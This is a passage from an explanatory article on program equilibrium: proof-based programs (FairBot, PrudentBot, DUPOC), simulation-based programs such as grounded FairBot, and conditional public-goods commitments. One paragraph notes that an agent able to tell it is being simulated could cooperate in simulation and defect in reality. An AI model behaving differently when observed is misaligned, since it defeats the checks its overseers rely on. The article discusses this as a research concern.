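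A commenter there also makes the more basic objection that an agent should see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it for its consequences, whereas the Löbian agent cooperates because it finds a proof that the other will. DUPOC's code doesn't refer to payoffs, so a player has to weigh the consequences before choosing DUPOC.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

DUPOC is a bounded version of an earlier design called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, of any length, that the other program cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first showing, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot is not a program in the usual sense, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. However, the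 logic is much tidier without a limit on proof length.

The proof by Barasz and colleagues covers two FairBots with different texts. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so

□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*),

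and Löb's theorem yields "*A* and *B*". The two FairBots can use different programming languages and even different axioms. The axioms may contradict each other, as long as both sets can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

Barasz and colleagues find one fault with FairBot. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 in the donation game when it could safely have earned 3. They answer the suggestion that this is a virtue with a deliberately silly example. Somebody with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Many things resemble such a cooperator but aren't agents to whom anyone owes reciprocity. The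 argument is less persuasive when the unconditional cooperator is a person or acts for one, since that person bears the loss.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, makes two checks and cooperates only if both succeed:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. A stronger system proves that the other program defects against a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. FairBot and other PrudentBots pass both checks. PrudentBot needs a check of this kind to tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator, since both provably cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program in their framework can tell the two apart if it bases its action only on provable facts about the other program's behaviour towards it.

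The second check needs a stronger system because, by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing that Peano arithmetic has no proof of this falsehood amounts to showing that it is consistent. The second check therefore uses PA+1, which is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If both checks used the same system, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

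Oesterheld combined earlier results with a new proof to show that the unbounded forms of DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. Developers from different communities could therefore choose different programs from this family and still get 2 each, whereas an exact-match program gets 0 against any of them.

It is less clear how well PrudentBot works when its proof searches are limited. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to carry over with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since built one that applies the same limit to both checks. It defects against an unconditional cooperator. Whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be to certify that another search has failed.

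### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet. A symmetry argument supports the conjecture but is incomplete. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two actions exchanged, so the two should do opposite things, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But exchanging the actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If a proof about cooperation were slightly shorter than the matching proof about defection, one search might succeed and the other fail.

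Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which.

Swapping the two action symbols throughout any proof in this system produces a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same number of symbols. The proof remains valid because the axioms of arithmetic do not contain the action symbols, the rules of logic treat both symbols alike, and the new axiom is still an axiom after the swap.

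DUPOC(*k*) searches for a proof that CUPOD(*k*) cooperates with it. Swapping cooperation and defection throughout turns this into CUPOD(*k*)'s search for a proof that DUPOC(*k*) defects against it, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible in a sound proof system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

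A statement about a program has to name the program, normally by a code number, and exchanging the action symbols would not turn DUPOC's number into CUPOD's. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the names from the action symbols, so that the exchange converts one name into the other.

Unlike the results based on Löb's theorem, this result holds for every budget, provided both programs have the same budget. The table gives the row player's payoff in the donation game when budgets are equal and large.

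| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Against these four programs, DUPOC never does worse than CUPOD and sometimes does much better. Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria of the donation game when players choose from eight programs, including these four. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

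The researchers wrote all these results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a sceptical reader can concentrate on the ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean.

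More than half of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof's verification grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. This also confirms, for a concrete system, that two DUPOCs cooperate.

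Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets a short list of conditions. The result for DUPOC against CUPOD is less general because it relies on a symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their concrete proof system. It would not cover agents whose proof checker had a shorter name for one action than for the other.

### The cost of searching for proofs

The time an alphabetical search takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, far more than any computer could check. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that even the finite versions of their programs might need intractably long computations. Duclaux and colleagues also avoid running the searches, and instead prove what the programs would do.

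Critch and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require alphabetical order. The bounded version of Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the list of candidate proofs begins with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs find it and finish in a fraction of a second.

Agents could also exchange proofs, since the time needed to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. The recipient doesn't have to trust the sender, because the checker rejects an invalid proof. Critch and colleagues imagine a version of this for institutions called a "cooperative affidavit". Two institutions inspect each other's rules and staff, attach the records, and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Each has a policy of cooperating once it is convinced that the other will, and the document convinces both. It is not a contract and adds no penalties, so it works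 only if those policies are already in place.

This reply shows that agents can avoid the exponential search when somebody has already found a proof. But if the other program defects, there is no proof to find, and DUPOC must exhaust its budget before it defects. A program that gave up early would still be unexploitable, but the proof of mutual cooperation relies on each program finding any proof that fits within its budget, so cooperation under a shortened search would need a new argument. A ready-made proof also works only for the programs it was written for. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how quickly agents can verify each other and how much their implementations may differ. For the fastest verification, developers would have to agree on a standard in advance, as they do with exact matching.

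In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. The Lean work does not settle this. Its theorem about two DUPOCs shows that some budget is large enough but not how large, and it doesn't include the proof that the programs themselves would have to find. The work does show that software can do much of the reasoning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as including an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

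The designers of these short programs wrote them to be easy to analyse. Cooper and colleagues object that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. A better search order or an exchange of proofs would not help if nobody can produce the proof. DUPOC would then defect even against a network that was going to cooperate, and the network's owner would get −1. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it rewards developers who make their programs' cooperation easy to verify. But it rewards only developers who know how to do so. Cooper and colleagues instead favour programs that run the other program, which they can do without understanding how it works.

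## Cooperating after simulating the other agent

The simplest program that decides by simulation runs the other program with its own text as the input and copies the result:

```
copy(other_program):
    do whatever other_program does against copy
```

This works if the other program decides without running `copy`. But if both players submit `copy`, they run into the regress that Howard noticed. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and each call waits for the result of the next, so neither program halts. Even if something stopped the calls, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both fit the rule.

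### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved both problems with ε-grounded FairBot (grounded FairBot for short), a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating the other agent.

```
grounded_fairbot(other_program):
    with probability e:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        do whatever other_program does against grounded_fairbot
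```

When both players submit this program, Row's copy cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise runs Column's copy, which also cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise runs Row's, and so on. The chance that this chain lasts for more than *n* runs is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so Row's program cooperates too.

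It does affect the time taken. Let *N* be the expected number of runs, including the one that Row's program starts with. After that run there is a chance of 1 − *e* that another chain of the same expected length follows, so

*N* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*e*.

With *e* = 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs, 19 of them simulations. Fewer than one chain in a hundred exceeds 100 runs.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with copying, and the action the program sometimes takes outright determines which one occurs. If the program defected with probability *e* and otherwise copied, two copies would always defect, as two CUPODs with large budgets do.

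### When defecting does not pay

Let Column replace grounded FairBot with a program that cooperates with it with probability *p*. Row's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. Column's expected payoff in the donation game is therefore

3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 3*e* + *p*(2 − 3*e*).

If *e* is below 2/3, this payoff rises with *p*, and Column does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If *e* is exactly 2/3, Column earns 2 whatever *p* is. Above 2/3, Row's program cooperates outright so often that Column does better by defecting. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium whenever *e* is at most 2/3. The players' values of *e* may differ, and in Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility, one of them can be zero.

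The limit on *e* depends on how much there is to gain from cooperating. If a player gives up *c* to cooperate and the other player gains *b*, then by the same calculation *e* can be at most 1 − *c*/*b*. When *c* is 1 and *b* is only 1.1, *e* can be at most 1/11, so the chain lasts at least eleven runs on average.

Unlike DUPOC, grounded FairBot is exploitable. With *e* = 0.05, a constant defector receives 3 in one encounter out of twenty, an average gain of 0.15. Row loses 1 in the same encounters, or 0.05 on average. Row can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller *e*, but the average loss is *e* and the average chain has 1/*e* runs, so halving the loss doubles the computation.

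The calculation uses the same *p* for Column's simulated and real behaviour. This is safe in the program game, because Column's program receives the same input in both cases and can't tell them apart. A real agent, however, might find clues that it is being simulated. If Column could recognise a simulation, it would cooperate there, defect in reality, and get 3. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) warn that hiding the difference may become difficult as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

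### Tit for tat in a single encounter

Grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. When Grounded FairBot cooperates outright, it acts like tit for tat in the first round. When it runs a simulation, it copies the simulated move as tit for tat copies the previous one. The earlier rounds are only simulated, however, so only the outermost programs' actions earn payoffs.

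Oesterheld generalised this into a method for two-player games that builds a program from a strategy for the repeated game. The strategy can be any that has an opening move and a rule for answering the other player's last move. The program makes the opening move with probability *e*, and otherwise runs the other program and applies the rule to that program's action. Oesterheld proved that such programs keep properties of the original strategies, including how far another player can exploit them.

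The recipe excludes strategies that need a longer memory, such as grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if the other player cooperated and switches otherwise.

Grounded FairBot responds only to behaviour, so an extra space in the other program's code makes no difference. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that grounded FairBot also cooperates with DUPOC and CIMCIC. PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it requires the other program to defect against a constant defector, and grounded FairBot cooperates with a constant defector with probability *e*. The two cooperate if PrudentBot accepts a program that defects in this test with probability at least θ, for some θ no greater than 1 − *e*.

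Like the original FairBot, grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld argued that this may be wise when a strategic opponent wrote the other program. Such an opponent could pick at random from a hierarchy of programs. The lowest always cooperates, and each of the others cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one below it. A player whose program defects against the lowest program gains 1 when facing it, but loses at least 2 when facing the next one up.

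The argument depends on who the opponents are. Filan pointed out that people submit badly designed programs to tournaments. Oesterheld agreed, guessing that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful, and thought a competitor should mostly try to exploit them. This is awkward to do by simulation alone. The program would have to predict how its opponent would respond if the program defected, and it's unclear which simulation would show this, because a version of the program that always defects is a different program.

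### Three or more players

With two opponents, a program would naturally want to run both. Then each run starts two more with probability 1 − *e*, so for small *e* the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra of simulations". Let *h* be the probability that everything eventually halts. Either the program acts outright, or both of its simulations must halt, so

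*h* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*h*².

For *e* below one half, the probability of halting is the smaller solution, *e*/(1 − *e*). If *e* = 0.05, this probability is 1/19, so the programs would fail to halt about 95% of the time.

A single simulation is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each player either gives 1 to everyone, including itself, or keeps 2. Each program can run one of the other two, chosen at random, and copy its move. This is an equilibrium if *e* is at most 1/3. It works because defecting hurts both of the other players, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

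In another game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 only by taking 3 units of payoff from one and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it or may be punishing player 3. Player 1 can't tell which from one simulation, and punishing the wrong player would reward the culprit. Cooper and colleagues show that simulating a single player can't sustain full cooperation in this game, however that player is chosen.

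They solve this by controlling when the simulations stop. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many numbers come before the first one below *e*. With *e* = 0.05 and the sequence 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, …, a program is on step 2. It runs all the programs, including its own, on the sequence without its first number, which puts them on step 1. It also runs them without the first two numbers, which puts them on step 0, where they act without running any simulations. The calls can't go deeper than the time step, so the programs halt. Each program can then respond to a complete history of what everyone did, which also makes grim trigger possible.

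### Shared and separate random numbers

If all the programs read the same random sequence, they are all on the same step and see the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that the program game then matches a repeated game that ends after each round with probability *e*. This leads to a folk theorem for any number of players. If a joint lottery over outcomes can produce payoffs that give each player strictly more than its security level, simulation-based programs can reach those payoffs in equilibrium for a small enough *e*.

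Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, prove a folk theorem for agents with a device that shows them both a simulation of their encounter. A single simulation does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, an agent watching a simulation knows that it is itself real and that its action can no longer influence the other agent, so it defects. Kovařík and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, with a small chance, such as 1%, that it runs no simulation and the agents must act immediately. An agent that sees a simulation may now be inside another one, so it has a reason to cooperate in case the real agents are watching. The possibility of being watched can also enforce unfair terms, such as requiring one agent to tolerate the other's defection whenever the number of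 nested simulations is divisible by ten.

The programs of Cooper and colleagues work without the device but need a common source of random numbers. Each player could include a random seed in their program, and the seeds could then be combined. But a finite seed means there is a highest possible time step, and a program on that step could safely defect because it can't be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect longer seeds to make this hard to exploit. The programs match a repeated game exactly only if the players also agree on the source and on *e*. Oesterheld told Filan that needing this agreement is a drawback of the newer design, although the programs still halt if the players choose slightly different values of *e*.

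Without a shared sequence of random numbers, each program simulates the others using its own, so the simulated histories differ. This can make punishment unreliable. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If any two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

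Imagine that the first pirate switches to a program that defects three quarters of the time. The program bases this choice on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations any one opponent runs, so simulating it repeatedly does not improve the chance of catching it. Each opponent sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other opponent and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire a lawyer with probability 9/16. The first pirate's average payoff is therefore

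(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the opponents respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, simulation-based programs cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates without shared randomness. By their definition, a simulation-based program can use the other programs only by running them, and can run them only against each other or against further simulation-based programs. Without the second restriction, a program could learn about another's text by running it against a program that compares texts. Tennenholtz's programs do sustain full cooperation in this game, because they compare texts, which lets all the players detect any change together and with certainty.

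The problem disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each player's action, as in the donation game. It then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide, and Cooper and colleagues obtain a folk theorem without shared randomness. The theorem covers every combination of payoffs that independent draws can produce and that gives each player strictly more than its security level. Simulation-based programs can therefore reach the unequal split of 2.5 and 0.5 in the donation game, as well as equal cooperation.

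In other games, it can help to give the players different kinds of program. In one example, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Let player 2 submit a program that always returns the $4, and let player 1's program run it before deciding whether to send. A single run isn't enough. If player 2 switched to a program that keeps everything with probability *q*, it would earn (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) on average, which reaches 2.25 at *q* = 1/4. That is more than the $2 it earns honestly. If player 1's program runs it twice with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, player 2 earns

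(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than 2. The honest program is then a best response. In the 2026 interview, Oesterheld still listed as open the question of exactly which payoffs simulation-based programs can reach without shared randomness.

### What simulation costs

The programs that simulate several others halt with probability 1, but for small *e* their expected running time is infinite. The number of calls grows exponentially with the time step, but most of them are duplicates. Cooper and colleagues show that if the programs store and reuse results, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/*e*. For two grounded FairBots, Oesterheld suggested that a program could recognise the situation, work out that every chain must end in cooperation, and skip the simulations.

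*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) makes running time part of the payoffs. If a player's program takes *t* steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a billion steps reduce the payoff by 0.1%. A program that never halts earns zero, the worst possible payoff because the model doesn't allow negative ones. This makes Tennenholtz's ban on loops unnecessary, so players can use any program.

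In Fortnow's equilibria, each program compares its text with the other's and simulates the other only if they differ. It then chooses the action that is worst for the deviating program's owner. Because the programs are deterministic, the simulation reveals the deviator's exact action in advance. The deviator can't protect itself by randomizing, so it can be pushed below its security level. The same method produces an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none, in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins $100. Both programs name 1 and split the prize, and if either player submits a different program, the other's program runs it and names a number one higher.

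Discounting undermines grounded FairBot, though. A program that always cooperates gets the full benefit of mutual cooperation against it without spending time on a simulation. A player who faces grounded FairBot should therefore switch to unconditional cooperation, and then the other player should switch to defecting. Fortnow's programs avoid this by punishing every change of text, including harmless ones.

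Agents are similarly tempted to skip the check when simulation costs money. Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and can entrust it to an AI made by the company Bobble. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including Alice's $100,000. Without simulation, Alice keeps her money in the bank, and neither she nor Bobble gains anything.

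Suppose Alice can now pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. In the better equilibrium, Bobble makes the AI defect with 7% probability, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Her expected loss from blind trust is 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as the price of a simulation. For Bobble, defecting succeeds one time in six and so earns $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average. If the price fell to $1,000, Alice would simulate just as often, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. As in other games with simulation, a bad equilibrium remains, in which the AI usually defects and Alice walks away.

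Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided the payoff deducted for simulating is small enough. The donation game has a second obstacle, because their model assumes that the simulator always responds in its own best interest, and its best response in that game is to defect whatever it sees. Simulation helps there only if the simulating player has also committed to rewarding cooperation, as grounded FairBot does.

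The option to simulate can also do harm, even to a player who can use it for free and doesn't have to. In the following game, Row is the possible simulator:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column always prefers left, so Row plays down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate, it can play right, knowing that Row will see this and respond with up. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

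The ability to simulate another agent can leave both worse off. In one example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint business, and the second protects the profit with a password. If the first can easily simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns anything.

Players also sometimes do best when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount, rather than when the reduction is as small as possible or simulation is ruled out. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the terms are unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either player can refuse to take part, so they profit only if the reduction is neither too small nor too large.

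## Published offers that depend on what others contribute

The programs so far choose between two actions, but in many shared problems each party chooses how much to contribute, as when countries cut emissions or donors give money. An agent can then publish a schedule that states the least it will contribute for each level of contribution by the others. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) calls this schedule a conditional commitment function. The agents don't have to simulate each other or prove anything, because a public rule turns all the schedules into one set of obligations. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) notes that the resulting equilibria are program equilibria with a restricted class of programs.

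### The largest profile that fits every schedule

Let *a*ᵢ be player *i*'s contribution beyond what it would do anyway, so that 0 means no extra effort. A profile lists one contribution for each player. Player *i*'s schedule *c*ᵢ gives, for any contributions *a*₋ᵢ by the others, the amount that *i* accepts as an obligation. A profile is feasible if it asks no player for more than its schedule allows:

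*a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ) for every player *i*.

The rule selects the largest feasible profile, and every player must then contribute at least its part of that profile. The schedules must be increasing, meaning here that a player's offer never falls when the others contribute more.

In the donation game, let 1 stand for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If both players publish "I cooperate if you do," the profiles (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both feasible, and the rule selects (1, 1). A player can't publish a promise to cooperate only if the other defects, because that schedule would be decreasing.

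If every player's schedule is increasing, there is a largest feasible profile. Suppose that profiles *a* and *b* are both feasible, and build a third by giving each player the larger of its two contributions. If player 1's contribution comes from *a*, its schedule allows that amount given what the others contribute in *a*. The others contribute at least as much in the new profile, so the schedule still allows it. The same holds for every player, so the new profile is feasible too. Combining all the feasible profiles in this way gives the largest one. At least one feasible profile always exists, because every schedule allows a contribution of 0.

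The argument fails with decreasing schedules. If two players each promise 1 only when the other gives 0, either player can contribute alone but they can't both contribute, and neither of those two profiles is larger than the other. Contributions also need an upper limit. Without one, two players who each promised double the other's contribution would have no largest profile.

The procedure for computing the profile starts with the most that each player ever offers. It lowers each contribution to what the player's schedule allows given the others' current contributions, and repeats this until nothing changes. No step goes below any feasible profile, because an increasing schedule allows at least as much when the others contribute more. The procedure therefore stops at the largest feasible profile. If the schedules have finitely many levels, it stops after finitely many steps.

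Heitzig also considers a rule that selects the smallest profile that honours every promise. With step-shaped schedules, all of its equilibria are at zero.

### Four countries and four laws

Heitzig and colleagues give an example in which four countries pass separate laws. Country A offers to cut its emissions by 1 unit for every 2 units of global cuts, up to 10 units. B, C and D each offer 8 units if global cuts reach 30. (A unit is a billion tonnes of carbon a year.)

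Because the global total includes a country's own cuts, A's offer to supply half the total is an offer to match the other countries' combined cuts, up to 10. B will cut 8 if the others cut at least 22, and so will C and D.

The highest offers are (10, 8, 8, 8). A's partners cut 24 between them, so A stays at its limit of 10. B's partners cut 26, which is more than the 22 it requires, and the same is true for C and D. No offer needs lowering, so these amounts become binding without a treaty once the last law is in force.

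Without D, the procedure runs as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest offers** | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| **After one reduction** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **After two reductions** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's partners now offer only 18, so B drops out, and C does the same. A then has nothing to match, so all the binding amounts are zero, though each country can still cut emissions on its own. A has lost nothing by legislating early, and if D passes its law later, the cuts of (10, 8, 8, 8) take effect.

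Schedules can also link different kinds of action. Heitzig reconstructs the package deal from the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, where governments had made at least 22 demands of each other. Eight commitments would have produced the same deal. The United States would reduce its oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth, and so on through Britain, Japan and Canada back to the United States. The other two commitments, by the United States and Japan, would be unconditional. Nobody in the circle has to go first, because the largest feasible profile contains all the concessions. But if one country withdrew, only the two unconditional concessions would remain.

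### Thresholds and smooth schedules

In the four-country example, thresholds make the outcome all or nothing. Suppose instead that B, C and D each offer to cut 3 units for every 8 that the other countries cut, up to a limit of 8. With all four countries, the result is still (10, 8, 8, 8), because the others' cuts total 26 for each of B, C and D, and three eighths of 26 is more than 8. Without D, the cuts by B and C first fall to 6.75, then to about 6.28, and approach 6. The binding amounts are (10, 6, 6), so the remaining countries still cut 22 of the original 34 units.

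A smooth schedule does not always prevent a collapse, however, because the outcome also depends on how generous the offers are. If B, C and D each offer 3 units for every 10 the others contribute, the four countries reach (10, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5), but without D all the amounts still go to zero. B's and C's contributions fall until they total less than 10, so A's matching contribution falls too, and each reduction causes another.

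Heitzig and colleagues see practical advantages in smooth schedules. A country in recession could lower its own schedule, and the other countries' obligations would adjust without new legislation. An early mover that promises to match others' cuts also gives later movers more to gain from joining, as a donor does by matching gifts to a charity. A threshold, however, guarantees what a country gets in return, so B never has to cut anything unless global cuts reach 30.

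### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Thresholds suit problems in which partial participation achieves little. One example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which inspired the mechanism. A candidate wins the US presidency with at least 270 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College, and each state decides by law how to award its share. The compact's member states will give their electoral votes to the winner of the nationwide popular vote, but only once they have at least 270 between them, enough to decide the election whatever the other states do.

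Lopez (2026) reported in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president* that Virginia joined the Compact in April 2026. As of late November 2026, the members were 18 states and the District of Columbia, which together had 222 electoral votes, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. The Compact applies to an election only if its members have 270 electoral votes on July 20 of that year.

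Each member has in effect published the same threshold schedule. Starting from full participation by the 19 members gives 222 votes, which is too few, so every obligation falls to zero, as it did without D. A state that switched alone could award its votes against its own voters' choice without ensuring that the national winner took office. The condition removes that risk for early members, but it also means that the 19 laws have not yet changed how any member awards its votes, although state legislators have been voting on the Compact since at least 2007.

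### Strong equilibria and the core

Heitzig's theorems assume that every player prefers to contribute less itself and never minds if the others contribute more, so without commitments, contributing nothing extra is a dominant strategy. Players do not randomize over schedules, and the resulting obligations are binding.

Under these assumptions, a contribution profile can result from a Nash equilibrium if and only if no player would prefer that everybody contribute nothing. As with Tennenholtz's folk theorem, the possible outcomes include very unequal profiles and the one in which nobody contributes.

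Two stricter tests narrow the choice. A set of schedules is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of players can jointly change their schedules so that all its members gain. A profile in the base game is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing their own contributions while everyone outside the group contributed zero. Heitzig's main theorem is that the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria are exactly the profiles in the core.

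In one of Heitzig's examples, three identical firms can raise the price of their product by cutting output, and these cuts are their contributions. Without an agreement, each firm produces 0.75 units and earns about 0.56.

- Suppose firms 1 and 2 each cut output by 0.375 and firm 3 cuts nothing. Firms 1 and 2 still earn about 0.56, while firm 3 earns about 1.13. This can be a Nash equilibrium, since neither of the first two gains by withdrawing alone.
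- It is not a strong one. Firms 1 and 2 could each cut 0.1875 without any help from firm 3 and earn about 0.63.
- If all three firms cut 0.25, each earns 0.75. No pair can match that by itself, so this profile is in the core.

The same agreement raises the price customers pay from 1.75 to 2.50. The theorem concerns only what is good for the players, and the customers aren't players.

The proof uses threshold schedules. Take a profile in the core, and let each player promise its part if all the others contribute at least theirs, and nothing otherwise. If a group changes its schedules so that one of its members contributes less, everybody outside the group drops to zero, and by the definition of the core the group can't profit from this. If all the members still contribute at least their parts, the outsiders contribute no more than before and can only benefit. A gain for the group would then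 hurt nobody, and a core profile leaves no such gain available. (For this last step, Heitzig's detailed proof uses a slightly stricter version of both terms, in which a group objects as soon as one member gains and none loses.)

The core can be empty, and then there is no strong equilibrium. Heitzig shows that the core isn't empty when each player's benefit depends on a weighted sum of contributions, with returns that don't diminish, and each player's costs depend only on its own contribution.

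The core also does not always contain the profile with the highest total welfare. In Heitzig's example of three countries cutting emissions, country 1 has the lowest cost of cutting but suffers least from climate change. Maximising total welfare would leave it with a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 if nobody made extra cuts. Country 1 would do better to withdraw its offer, so the first theorem rules out this profile even as an ordinary Nash equilibrium, although Heitzig writes that such an equilibrium could sustain it.

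### Getting from zero to cooperation

Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium, so players need a way to move away from it. Heitzig proposes a simple rule that requires no negotiation. All players start with schedules that offer nothing, then take turns. On its turn, a player picks its favourite of the profiles that the others' schedules allow and publishes the most generous schedule that never leaves it worse off than in that profile. Once each player has had one turn, the outcome is in the core.

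This requires players to be modest, since an early player may later see that it could have got more by offering less. For players who hold back by random amounts, Heitzig proves only that any outcome the process settles on is in the core. In 100 simulations of the three countries, each covering 30 years, all but a few came close to the core.

Laboratory experiments have tested a simpler version with people. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) found that conditional offers led to significantly higher contributions than ordinary voluntary giving. An earlier working paper, *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), describes an experiment of this kind with 195 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, participants could keep 10 points or contribute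 them to a project, and each contribution paid 6 points to every member of the group. A participant therefore lost 4 points by contributing, but everyone got 30 if all contributed and 10 if nobody did.

In some groups, participants chose whether to contribute. In the others, they named how many other contributors they required, and a computer selected the largest set of contributors that met everyone's condition. In one setting, all participants had the same payoffs and knew this. In the other, each had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who would get nothing. The table shows how often the participants who benefited from the project contributed in the last ten rounds.

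| | Conditional offers | Voluntary giving |
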